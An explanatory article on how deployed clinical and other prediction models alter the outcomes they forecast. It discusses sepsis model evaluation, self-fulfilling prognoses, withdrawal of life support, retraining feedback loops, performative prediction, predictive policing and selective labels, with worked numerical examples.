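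The most familiar criterion requires average PPV and NPV to stay above set thresholds. To estimate them, the analyst gives more weight to patients whose treatment was unusual for patients like them. If only one in ten high-risk patients goes without an appointment, each of those patients counts ten times. As trust in the model rises, that share might fall to one in 100, and the estimate then depends on a few patients who each count 100 times. Another criterion applies the same test within subgroups, which helps if the model's performance declines only in a group that the analyst thought to define.

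The remaining criterion requires that predicted risks be no more extreme than the true risks in any subgroup. It needs no weights, and in the simulations it detected declines more reliably than the other procedures that adjusted for treatment. It loses power when the decline affects patients who seldom receive the treatment. An alarm is also harder to interpret, because the model may have been slightly miscalibrated in a small group from the start.

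Randomisation sped up detection when the change affected outcomes with an appointment, but slowed it when the change affected outcomes without one, because more patients went without appointments when doctors decided who got them. Feng and colleagues also tested a naive procedure that ignored the effect of treatment. It was the fastest when risks rose for everyone, but only because the apparent PPV had already dropped at launch. In other cases it was among the slowest.

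An alarm from any of these procedures means that performance has probably changed, but it does not give the model's current sensitivity or PPV. The method of Ansari and colleagues is meant to estimate those.

### Treatment as an input

A model can include whether the patient was treated as an input, so that it predicts a lower risk for treated patients. This works only if the other inputs capture every reason for treatment that also affects the outcome. Most prediction models don't meet that condition, because their developers chose inputs to predict the outcome, not to isolate the effect of treatment.

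Suppose the training records contain 100 very ill patients whose risk would have been 60% without treatment, but doctors treated them and halved it to 30%. The other 900 patients received no treatment and had a risk of 10%. If the other inputs don't reflect how ill the patients were, the model will learn that treated patients have three times the risk of untreated ones. After launch, an alert prompts a doctor to treat someone, the patient's risk falls, and the model's prediction rises. The gap between prediction and outcome is larger than if treatment had not been an input.

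Similarly, *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) notes that prediction models commonly give drugs for high blood pressure a coefficient with the opposite sign to their causal effect. Replacing the coefficient with the causal value can make the model less accurate. To solve this, the paper uses one model for the patient's risk at the first visit, under current treatment, and another for the effect of any later change in treatment.

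A model's predictions can reflect the effect of treatment even when treatment is not an input. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes an example from the 1990s, when researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. They did die less often, because doctors usually sent them straight to intensive care.

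Suppose 20% of the asthma patients would have died with ordinary care, intensive care cut this to 5%, and 10% of other patients died. The model would correctly predict a 5% risk for asthma patients under existing practice. But if a hospital used that prediction to send them home, they would lose the intensive care that kept their risk low. Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would not reveal the danger, because the asthma patients in those records also received intensive care. Retraining a model on records from after its launch risks the same mistake, because its alerts helped determine who got treatment.

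### Sepsis models and the doctor's suspicion

Treatment can also make a poor model look good. If a model's inputs include antibiotics or test orders, the model can predict sepsis from signs that a doctor already suspects it. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of about 42.9 million hospital stays in which models using only administrative data and records of staff activity, without lab results, vital signs or clinical notes, came close to the published accuracy of models with the full patient record.

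*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined a widely used sepsis model from Epic, a US supplier of medical records software. The researchers used 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. For each stay, they took the model's highest score up to a cut-off point. They then moved the cut-off earlier, to the first sign of treatment, which was an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test.

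| Predictions included | AUC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model's predictions were no better than chance before doctors had started to act. In 85% of the sepsis cases, there was a sign of treatment before the patient met the formal criteria, so a test that includes all predictions up to that point still gives the model credit for many cases that doctors had already spotted.

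However, some of the drop from 0.62 to 0.47 occurred because less information is available earlier in a stay. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used data such as vital signs and age but not doctors' orders. Its AUC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, compared with 0.15 for Epic's model, so access to doctors' orders may explain only the smaller part of the drop in Epic's AUC.

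Epic's second version does much better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 using only predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and from 0.80 to 0.90 using only those made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. Among the cases it caught, the median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that first order, depending on the health system.

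The model was already sending alerts during the study, which could have inflated its measured accuracy. The study's definition of sepsis required a culture and antibiotics, so an alert that led a doctor to order both could help make the patient count as a case. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the new model's launch, which is evidence against a large effect. But the hospitals had previously used alerts from the old model, and those alerts could have affected the earlier rate in the same way.

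Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* by running the second version with its scores hidden from doctors for 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts. Using a similar definition of sepsis, they found an AUC of 0.89. The AUC did not fall when they kept only predictions made before orders for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 when they kept only those made before the first lactate test.

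The lactate result is hard to interpret. If doctors order the test because they suspect a problem, the drop suggests that the model partly relies on their suspicion, but some hospitals order it as routine screening. The earlier cut-off also seems to have changed which patients were compared, because the area under the precision-recall curve, which tends to rise when the event is more common, went up from 0.24 to 0.38 while the AUC fell. Yang and colleagues therefore warn that the difference in performance between two cut-offs cannot measure how much a model relies on doctors' judgement. They recommend comparing similar patients over the same prediction period where possible.

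## How a harmful model can keep looking accurate

Effective treatment can make a useful model look inaccurate, as with the sepsis warnings that doctors acted on. Conversely, a model can cause deaths while its measured accuracy holds steady or even improves, because some predictions are self-fulfilling, meaning they prompt action that brings about the predicted outcome.

In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical medical centre that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so experts advise the centre to treat fewer people. It decides to keep treating those likely to live longest, and builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate before treatment. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so they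 lose the radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre is now withholding it from the patients it helped while still treating patients it doesn't help.

Suppose there are 100 patients with fast-growing tumours and 100 with slow-growing ones. In the fast group, 40% survive with radiotherapy and 20% without it. In the slow group, 60% survive either way.

| | Before (everyone treated) | After (only slow group treated) |
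|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing tumours | 40 survive, 60 die | 20 survive, 80 die |
| Slow-growing tumours | 60 survive, 40 die | 60 survive, 40 die |
| All patients | 100 survive, 100 die | 80 survive, 120 die |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die, yet the AUC goes up. This model makes only two different predictions, one for each group. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that in such cases the AUC is simply the average of sensitivity and specificity:

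AUC = ½ × (share of survivors who were in the slow group + share of deaths that were in the fast group)

before: ½ × (60/100 + 60/100) = 0.60

after: ½ × (60/80 + 80/120) = 0.71

The model ranks patients as it did before. The extra deaths were all in the group it had already ranked lower, so the survival gap between the groups grew from 20 points to 40, and the ranking now fits the outcomes better.

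If the centre had instead used the same model to stop treating the slow group, nobody's survival would have changed, the AUC would have stayed at 0.60, and 100 patients would have avoided the side effects. The centre's mistake was to choose patients by their expected survival instead of by how much radiotherapy would extend it. *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (2026) makes the same distinction between targeting people by baseline risk and by how much a decision would help them.

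Doctors use forecasts in this way. Prognostic scores for small-cell lung cancer, such as the Manchester score, are meant to help them avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook. Whether this harms those patients depends on whether they would have benefited from more treatment.

### When harm and accuracy go together

Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model harmful if some group of patients has worse outcomes under the new treatment policy than under the old one. They call it self-fulfilling if its AUC is at least as high after deployment as before. The second definition concerns only measured accuracy, so a model that helps patients can also meet it.

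Their theorem is that some models are both harmful and self-fulfilling under the following conditions:

- The model uses a single feature with two values, such as fast or slow growth.
- Before deployment, doctors treated everyone or no one.
- After deployment, they treat patients whose predicted probability is above a threshold, which includes one group and excludes the other.
- The proportion of patients in each group stays the same.

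The predicted outcome can be good, such as survival, or bad, such as a heart attack. If treatment never makes that outcome less likely, the AUC cannot fall, provided that the outcome is not certain in either group. A hospital meets this condition if it gives an effective treatment only to the patients most likely to survive. If treatment makes the predicted outcome less likely in both groups, the AUC must fall. This is usually the case when doctors give an effective drug to patients at high risk of a heart attack, and it is why the predictions in the previous section were self-defeating.

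The new policy causes harm if it takes away a treatment that helped or adds one that hurt. Neither this condition nor the one for the AUC depends on how accurate the model was on past records, so good results in a validation study, even at several other hospitals, cannot rule out this kind of harm.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also ran a numerical experiment in which they varied the size of the groups, their risks and the effect of treatment. Harmful self-fulfilling models appeared without extreme treatment effects or large differences in the effect between groups. In some cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1. The experiment can't be used to estimate how many hospitals have this problem.

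### Inferring harm from a change in AUC

Under the conditions of the theorem, only one group's treatment changes. If the AUC rises, either the group with the better forecast did better than before or the group with the worse forecast did worse. Anyone who knows the old policy can tell which group changed, and so whether the model did harm:

| Patients treated after deployment | Patients treated before | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
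|---|---|---|---|
| Those with a good forecast | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Those with a good forecast | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Those with a bad forecast | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Those with a bad forecast | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy example belongs in the top row. The bottom row includes successful warning systems, which lead doctors to treat high-risk patients who previously went untreated. In that row, a falling AUC is a sign that the model is helping.

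The table can fail when a hospital treats some patients but not all, as real hospitals usually do. Suppose the cancer centre had been treating a random half of each group, and that radiotherapy raises survival from 20% to 40% in the fast group and from 50% to 70% in the slow group. Before deployment, 30 patients in the fast group and 60 in the slow group survive. The centre then treats only the slow group, and 20 patients in the fast group and 70 in the slow group survive. Ninety patients survive in both periods, but the AUC rises from 0.65 to 0.75. The AUC would also rise if radiotherapy helped the slow group slightly more, in which case the new policy would save lives overall, or slightly less, in which case more patients would die.

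Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave mixed policies like this one, and models with more than two groups, to future work. They recommend the table only for judging afterwards whether a model that a hospital deployed without proper evaluation did harm. For new models, they prefer trials that give randomly selected caregivers access to the predictions.

### What calibration can reveal

Poor calibration would have been a warning sign in the radiotherapy example. A model that fits the old records predicts 40% survival for the fast group, but only 20% survive after deployment. But researchers check calibration much less often than discrimination, so they could easily miss this.

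The size of the error follows from a short formula for each group:

change in survival = change in share treated × effect of treatment

For the fast group, this product is (0 − 1) × (0.40 − 0.20) = −0.20. For the slow group it is zero, because nothing changes. A model that was well calibrated before deployment will stay well calibrated only if the product is zero in both groups, meaning that in each group either the treatment did not change or it made no difference to outcomes. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is not useful for treatment decisions.

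That conclusion is right about the outcome the model predicts, but a model can be useful in other ways. If the centre had stopped treating the slow group instead, the model would have stayed perfectly calibrated, and 100 people would have avoided the side effects of a treatment that did nothing for them. The proof also relies on there being only two groups. With more features, patients with the same predicted risk could respond differently to a change in treatment, and calibration would stay the same if some gained as much as others lost.

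Poor calibration after deployment doesn't prove harm either. Suppose another centre had treated no one, so its model predicted 20% survival for fast-growing tumours. If the centre starts treating those patients and 40% survive, its model is also wrong by 20 points, but 20 more of every 100 patients survive. Fewer survivors than predicted suggests harm and more suggests benefit, but a change in the patients or in the rest of their care could produce either error.

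*Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to estimate a model's effect on outcomes from an earlier trial of a different model. It assumes that patients do at least as well with a correct prediction as with an incorrect one. Comparing the new model's predictions with those in the trial then gives upper and lower bounds on the average outcome under the new model. In five simulations based on bail-decision data, the bounds always contained the true value. For one retrained model, the bounds were 0.62 and 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the true value was 0.73.

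The method also assumes that predictions don't influence the facts used to check them. That is reasonable for diagnosis, because software that reads an X-ray doesn't affect whether the patient already has pneumonia. The assumption would not hold for the radiotherapy model, since some of its predictions of death came true because the centre acted on them.

### Withdrawing life support

The most direct evidence on self-fulfilling forecasts comes from intensive care, although most of it concerns doctors' judgement rather than AI. Patients in a coma after a cardiac arrest often die because doctors and families stop life support, believing the patient will not recover. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* describes such a patient, Hans, whose doctors expect severe brain damage. Letting him die may be reasonable, but once he dies, nobody can find out whether the forecast was wrong.

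Withdrawing life support because of a poor forecast can make forecasts look more reliable than they are. Suppose doctors expect a poor outcome for 100 patients, ten of whom would recover with continued life support. The doctors withdraw it from 90 patients, including nine of those ten. Only one patient recovers, so the forecast appears to have been 99% accurate, when its true accuracy was 90%. Doctors can discover when a forecast was too optimistic, because those patients stay on life support and their doctors see what happens.

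A model trained on these records can learn the doctors' pessimism as if it were a fact about the illness. *Self-fulfilling prophecies and machine learning in resuscitation science* (2023) lists this among several ways machine learning can reproduce the problem, and another is that a once-correct forecast can become self-fulfilling as medicine improves. Balcarcel and colleagues give the example of a model that helps decide who gets ECMO, which uses a machine to oxygenate the blood outside the body. If doctors deny ECMO to anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%, they will not discover that better equipment could now save some of those patients.

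Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, tried to estimate how many such patients might have recovered. They used records of 2,391 people who arrived at one US centre in a coma after a cardiac arrest between 2010 and 2022. Of these, 620 woke up and survived to discharge, while 340 were brain-dead or still unresponsive at discharge. The other 1,431 died in circumstances that left their potential for recovery unclear. For 867 of them, doctors had withdrawn life support because they expected a poor neurological outcome. The other 564 died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest, and the researchers included them in this group because doctors might have treated them less aggressively.

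A panel of 38 international experts reviewed all 1,431 cases, usually with three or four experts to a case. They looked at brain scans and other records, then separately estimated each patient's chance of waking up and surviving to discharge if life support had continued.

| Estimated chance of recovery | At least one expert gave this estimate | All experts gave this estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 64% of cases | 16% of cases |
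| 5% or more | 31% | 5% |
| 10% or more | 14% | 1% |

The 64% figure includes every patient to whom at least one expert gave a 1% chance of recovery. The median estimate was below 1%, so the experts thought most of these patients would have died or remained unconscious anyway. But they often disagreed about whether a patient had any realistic chance, which is a reason to doubt records that count all these deaths as inevitable.

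The timing is also concerning. Half of the withdrawals of life support for poor neurological prognosis took place within 76 hours of the cardiac arrest, but a quarter of the patients who recovered took more than 91 hours to wake up. Patients who are still unconscious after three days can therefore recover, although those who woke late may have had milder injuries than the patients whose life support was withdrawn, so this doesn't show that the others would have woken too.

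### Why the size of the effect is hard to measure

If all 1,431 patients would have had poor outcomes, the overall share of patients with a good outcome would be 26%. If all would have recovered, it would be 86%. Neither assumption is believable, but the records alone cannot narrow the range.

Expert opinion can narrow the uncertainty only if the experts are right. Without telling the experts, Elmer and colleagues included 30 cases of patients who had recovered, and the experts recognised that these patients had good prospects. But no such check is possible for the patients who died. The experts knew that those patients had died, and they had trained in hospitals where withdrawing life support hides mistakes. Experts from the hospital that had treated the patients also gave lower estimates of recovery than experts from elsewhere, perhaps because they knew local practice better or because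 they shared their colleagues' pessimism.

Another approach is to find similar patients who stayed on life support. Researchers in Pittsburgh did this for severe traumatic brain injury, using data from more than 500 people. They estimated that over a third could regain partial independence if care continued, according to NR Times' *Early care withdrawal may limit recovery after severe TBI, study suggests* (2026). Unmeasured confounding would make that estimate too high if doctors withdrew support from patients who looked worse in ways that nobody recorded. There can also be too few similar patients to compare, because almost nobody with the most severe injuries stays on life support.

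Comparing different places avoids some of this. Lagebrant, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy on long-term neurological outcome*, matched cardiac arrest patients from studies that permitted withdrawal with patients from studies that did not. But hospitals in different countries may differ in other ways. Elmer and colleagues point out that doctors who can't withdraw life support may still give less intensive treatment to patients they consider hopeless.

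Some evidence suggests that careful forecasts carry little risk. *Prognostic value of 'late' electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* describes a protocol under which doctors combined several kinds of test and usually observed patients for at least seven days. Some patients with poor results stayed on life support and left hospital unconscious, and long-term follow-up found no unexpected late recoveries among them. This is reassuring about forecasts made after a week, but it is weak evidence about those made after two or three days. For severe brain injuries, the Neurocritical Care Society recommends waiting at least 72 hours before deciding to withdraw life-sustaining treatment, according to the research review *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments*.

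*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests that AI systems could give less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. That would reduce the effect of false confirmations in the training data. But the patients given full weight would mostly be those whose doctors saw some hope, and a model trained mainly on them could be too optimistic about everyone else.

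## What happens when a model is retrained on outcomes it influenced

When a model's predictions stop matching outcomes, the usual remedy is to retrain it on newer records. Those records include the effects of what people did in response to the old model, so a new model can fit them well and still lead to worse decisions than the one it replaces.

Suppose that in a group of similar patients, 50% will have a stroke if they don't take a certain drug and 20% will have one if they take it. The drug has side effects, so doctors give it only to patients whose predicted risk is above 40%. The first model, trained on records from before the drug was available, predicts a 50% risk for these patients. Each year, the hospital retrains the model on the previous year's records.

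| Year | Predicted risk | Who gets the drug | Strokes per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Everyone | 200 |
| 2 | 20% | No one | 500 |
| 3 | 50% | Everyone | 200 |
| 4 | 20% | No one | 500 |

Each model fits the records it was trained on exactly, but its predictions are off by 30 percentage points in the year the hospital uses it. The average is 350 strokes per 1,000 patients a year. It would have been 200 if the hospital had kept the first model, even though that model's predictions would have looked badly wrong every year.

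Retraining on all the records, instead of just the latest year's, would make things worse. With the same number of patients each year, the predicted risk would settle near 40%, sometimes just above the threshold and sometimes just below it. Patients would get the drug in about one year in three. Over the long run, strokes would average 400 per 1,000 patients, almost exactly matching the prediction.

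In *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024) simulated a similar case in which people's risks differ. Bad outcomes fell from about half of cases to about one in 33 with the first model, then rose again after retraining. Boeken and colleagues define the retraining effect as the difference in average outcomes between a retrained model and its predecessor. In the stroke example, this effect is a 30-percentage-point increase in the stroke rate in year 2.

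### The theory of performative prediction

Economists and sociologists studied forecasts that change what they forecast long before machine learning researchers did. For example, traders used the Black–Scholes–Merton option-pricing formula so widely that actual prices moved closer to its predictions. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave machine learning a general mathematical framework for such effects.

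The standard theory of machine learning assumes that data come from a fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues let the distribution depend on the model. They write θ (theta) for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and D(θ) for the distribution of cases and outcomes that results when people act on that model. A loss function, ℓ(z; θ), measures how wrong the model is about a case z. The model's performative risk is its average loss on the data it brings about:

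PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z from D(θ)

"Risk" here means prediction error, not danger. A performatively optimal model has the lowest possible performative risk. Retraining would leave a performatively stable model unchanged, because it already has the lowest average loss on the data it brings about. In the stroke example, a stable model would have to predict the stroke rate that results from its own prediction. No model can do this, because predictions above 40% lead to a rate of 20% and all others lead to a rate of 50%.

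Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model under the following conditions:

- **Limited sensitivity.** A small change in the model causes at most a proportionately small change in the data. The number ε (epsilon) is an upper limit on the ratio of the second change to the first.
- **Strong convexity.** Plotted against the model's parameters, the loss curves upwards everywhere by at least a certain amount, γ (gamma). It therefore has one clear minimum, which small changes in the data can't move far.
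- **Smoothness.** The slope of the loss changes gradually, by at most β (beta) for each unit of change in the model or the data.
- **Weak enough feedback.** ε is smaller than γ/β.

Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ, which is less than 1. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge.

The stroke example fails the first condition. Raising the prediction from 40% to 41% cuts the stroke rate by 30 points, and raising it to only 40.001% would cut the rate by just as much, so no finite ε is large enough. Squared error, the usual loss function, is strongly convex and smooth, so the loss function is not the problem.

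Retraining would converge if doctors responded gradually. Suppose the share of patients they give the drug to equals the predicted risk, θ. The stroke rate is then 0.5 − 0.3θ, so ε is 0.3. For squared error, γ/β is 1, so the last condition holds too. Successive models predict 50%, 35%, 39.5% and 38.2%, and the predictions settle at about 38.5%.

Perdomo and colleagues found the same contrast in a simulation based on records of 18,357 borrowers. A bank repeatedly retrained a model that predicted defaults, and applicants responded by changing things such as their number of open credit lines. Retraining converged within a few rounds when such changes were hard for applicants to make, but not when they were easy.

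### How a stable model can do harm

The stable model in the gradual version of the stroke example is perfectly calibrated. It predicts a 38.5% risk of stroke, doctors treat 38.5% of patients, and 38.5% have a stroke. But if everyone got the drug, only 20% would have one. Stability means only that predictions match the outcomes they lead to, and those outcomes can be bad.

Retraining can also remove a warning sign. In the radiotherapy example from the previous section, the survival forecast for patients with fast-growing tumours was 20 points too high after deployment. Retraining would correct the forecast, but the centre would still not treat those patients. The model would then be stable and well calibrated, and the extra deaths would continue.

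A performatively optimal model can be just as harmful. With squared error, the optimal prediction in the gradual stroke example is about 41%, which leads to 378 strokes per 1,000 patients. Doctors would treat everyone only if the model predicted 100%, but that prediction has the highest performative risk because only 20% of patients would then have a stroke. A hospital could choose a loss function that counts strokes, but that function would not measure accuracy.

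Stable and optimal models can also differ. Perdomo and colleagues show that they must be close if the loss is strongly convex, the loss doesn't change too fast with the data, and the data respond only weakly to the model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) emphasises that they can be far apart when these conditions don't hold, and develops methods for finding the optimal model directly.

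But a model can reduce its performative risk by making people more predictable. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin whose chance of landing heads depends partly on the prediction. With one choice of numbers, the stable model correctly predicts a 64% chance of heads. The optimal model predicts 75%, which raises the real chance to only 67.5%. Its average error is still lower, because a flip is easier to predict when the chance of heads is further from 50%.

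A bank's model could do something similar by exaggerating the risk of the bank's riskier applicants. The bank would charge them higher interest, which would lead more of them to default and make defaults easier to predict. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works in this field, describes a related measure called performative power, which is how much a firm can influence people's behaviour. A firm with a lot of this power can steer people towards outcomes that make it more money.

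### Simulations of retraining in hospitals

*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) uses theory and constructed examples to study what happens when a new risk score replaces one that doctors already act on. Successive scores can alternate between two values, as in the stroke example. A new score can also perform worse than the old one, even when it is fitted with a better method, because the records used to fit it include the effects of doctors acting on the old score. If repeated updating settles, the result is not necessarily the best one available for the same cost.

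*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulated a self-fulfilling loop using records of 31,269 intensive care stays at a Boston hospital, about 10% of which ended in death. The simulation assumed that if the model wrongly predicted death and the doctor trusted it, the patient received palliative care instead of treatment and died. It also assumed that a wrong prediction of survival changed nothing, because that patient would have died anyway.

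The false positive rate, which is the share of survivors for whom the model wrongly predicts death, started at 20%. Among 1,000 patients, 900 of whom would have survived, the model would wrongly predict 180 deaths. If doctors trusted all of these predictions, the next batch of training data would contain 280 deaths instead of 100. The new model would then predict death for more patients, and the cycle would repeat.

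In tests on separate patients whose outcomes the model had not affected, the false positive rate kept rising while the AUC stayed stable. Retraining had moved more patients above the threshold for a prediction of death but had barely changed their ranking. Adam and colleagues reset the threshold after every update to hold the false positive rate at 20%, but they partly used records in which the wrong predictions had already come true.

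The results depended heavily on how the hospital updated the model. Retraining on only the past year's data was among the worst methods, although earlier research on the same hospital's records had recommended it for coping with a change of records software. False positives rose more slowly when retraining included older data or when doctors relied partly on their own judgement. The best remedy tested was to exclude from retraining every new patient the model had predicted would die.

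Adam and colleagues describe this as a worst-case analysis. Real doctors rarely let one prediction decide whether a patient gets treatment, and some patients would survive without it. But never updating a model isn't a good solution either, because patients, definitions of disease and medical practice all change over time, as Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*.

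In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) simulated the opposite loop, in which correct warnings save lives. They used data on 130,000 patients from two hospital systems. In the first experiment, they divided intensive care records into ten periods, trained a model to predict death on one period and simulated its use in the next. They then changed some correctly predicted deaths to survivals, retrained the model and repeated the process. Each time, they set the threshold to give 90% sensitivity.

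Even when only 5% of correct warnings saved a life, one round of retraining cut specificity from 44% to 27% and the AUC from 0.82 to 0.74. Specificity averaged 48% over all rounds, compared with 60% for a model that had no effect on care. It averaged 41% when 50% of correct warnings saved a life. The retrained models also tended to underestimate risk, as in year 2 of the stroke example.

Simulated deaths from neglect probably also contributed to the large drop at 5%. Vaid and colleagues assumed that doctors would neglect some patients whom the model predicted would survive, so they changed the outcome to death for 1% of the patients for whom that prediction was correct. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 patients would die without the model. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 44%, the warnings would save 45 people and about 40 would die from neglect. Deaths among patients predicted to survive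 lower a model's accuracy especially sharply, so neglect may explain much of the drop. That would also fit the fairly small further decline when the warnings saved ten times as many people.

Another experiment showed how one model can affect the training of another. A hospital used a model to predict kidney injury, then built a second model to predict death. Of the 1,074 deaths in the second model's training data, 404 had followed a kidney injury within 72 hours. If half of the first model's correct warnings had worked, 185 of those deaths would not have happened. With that change to the data, the second model's AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.83 and its specificity from 63% to 54%. Its developers could easily miss the cause, because nobody had used the second model on patients.

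Vaid and colleagues also simulated using both models at once. They assumed that acting on one model's prediction would change the patient's condition enough to invalidate the other's. In the simulation, acting on 75% of correct warnings invalidated 5,841 of the 23,053 predictions about kidney injury and 6,962 of those about death. Many real treatments would change a patient's condition less than the simulation assumed.

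Leaving out patients whose doctors had acted on a prediction did not fully restore performance, nor did adding an input to record that the doctors had acted. Both remedies also require a record of which predictions doctors acted on, which Vaid and colleagues urge hospitals to start keeping.

These simulations show that retraining can cause harm by making models misjudge risk. Retrained models overestimate risk if predictions tend to come true because people act on them, and underestimate it if people prevent the predicted outcomes. But the researchers chose how doctors would respond and how well treatment would work, so the simulations cannot show how much damage retraining does in real hospitals.

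### Predictive policing

Police departments can face a similar loop, because officers are more likely to discover crimes in the places they patrol. Suppose each patrol discovers 11 crimes a year in district A and 10 in district B. The department starts with the same number of patrols in each district, then divides each year's patrols in proportion to the crimes discovered the year before.

| | Share of patrols in district A |
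|---|---|
| At the start | 50% |
| After 1 year | 52% |
| After 10 years | 72% |
| After 25 years | 92% |

Each patrol finds only 10% more crime in district A than in the other district, but A eventually gets nearly all the patrols. If the two districts had the same amount of crime but A started with 60% of the patrols, 60% of discovered crimes would be in A every year, so the records would seem to support the unequal allocation indefinitely.

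Adam and colleagues describe a paper by Ensign and colleagues, *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018), that makes this argument mathematically using a Pólya urn. In the simplest version, someone repeatedly draws a coloured ball and puts it back with another of the same colour, so colours that come up early become more likely later. If the colours stand for districts and the new balls for discovered crimes, all the police eventually go to one district, even when crime rates differ only slightly.

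One correction is to divide the crimes discovered in each district by the number of patrols there. In the example, this gives 11 and 10 every year, and A's share of patrols stays at 52%. But the correction assumes that twice as many patrols discover twice as many crimes. If extra patrols mostly find crimes that other officers have already recorded, it will underestimate crime in heavily patrolled districts.

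The loop also depends on training the model only on crimes that the police discover themselves. Residents report burglaries whether or not a patrol is nearby, so including their reports adds some data that doesn't depend on where officers went. These reports have their own bias if people in some districts are less willing to call the police.

Patrols can also prevent crime, which Perdomo and colleagues give as an example of a prediction that makes the predicted event less likely. If patrols deter more crimes than they discover, recorded crime will fall where the police go, and a retrained model may send patrols elsewhere until crime rises again in the first area. This would resemble the alternating stroke example more than the runaway urn.

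A real department may therefore behave quite differently from either model. Its officers also respond to emergency calls, and its commanders may ignore the predictions. Finding out which effect is stronger requires a measure of crime that doesn't depend on patrols, such as a survey of victims, along with records of where officers actually went.

### Deciding whether to retrain

Fybish and Susnjak distinguish shifts in the data that come from outside the model, such as an ageing population, from shifts that the model causes. Retraining is a reasonable response to the first kind but can make the second kind worse. The kind of shift can't be identified from a drop in accuracy, and both kinds can happen at once.

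Boeken and colleagues suggest that a warning system should predict what would happen if nobody used it. In year 2 of the stroke example, that prediction is 50%, while the latest records show 20%. If the hospital knows that everyone took the drug and that the drug lowers risk by 30 percentage points, it can add those points back. But they also show that, in general, records from after launch are not enough to make this correction. It requires either a randomised experiment or further assumptions and data, such as measurements of the same additional variables with and without the system.

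The conditions for convergence are also hard to apply to modern AI. The original guarantee requires a convex loss, and a neural network's loss is generally not convex in its parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) reformulates the theory to make the data depend on the model's predictions instead of its parameters. This makes sense because two networks with different parameters but identical predictions would affect people in the same way. Convergence would still not guarantee good outcomes for patients.

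Most of this theory also assumes researchers already know that predictions affect outcomes. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) proposes that, before training a model, researchers check this by assigning predictions at random and comparing the outcomes. By its formula, they would need at least 20 cases in each group to detect a difference between outcome rates of 50% and 20%, but more than 7,000 to detect one between 11% and 10%. A hospital with few patients could therefore miss a small effect that still accumulates over many rounds of retraining.

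## Outcomes that are recorded only for some decisions

Some decisions determine whether there is any outcome to record. In most of the hospital examples so far, the records show what happened to every patient, even if treatment changed it. But a court that detains a defendant can't learn whether he would have come back for trial if released, and a lender sees repayment only on the loans it made. Machine learning researchers call the outcome a model learns to predict a "label", and they call outcomes like these selective labels, after *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues.

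Suppose 200 defendants have files that look identical to a model. For 100 of them, a relative came to court and promised to bring them back, and 5% of this group would miss their trial if released. Nobody came for the other 100, and 35% of them would miss it. The judge releases the first group and jails the second. Only the released group has recorded outcomes, so a model trained on them gives all 200 defendants a risk of 5%, and a test against those outcomes confirms that figure. Releasing everyone would double the number of people released, but 40 of the 200, or 20%, would miss their trial, rather than the 5% the model predicts.

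The relative's presence is an unmeasured confounder, because it isn't in the file. The error can also go the other way. If judges jail people for reasons that have little to do with risk, the detained may be no more dangerous than the released. Liu, Molinari and Velez warn in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) that a model may then look most accurate where it is wrong, as when it rates people as dangerous who would not have reoffended.

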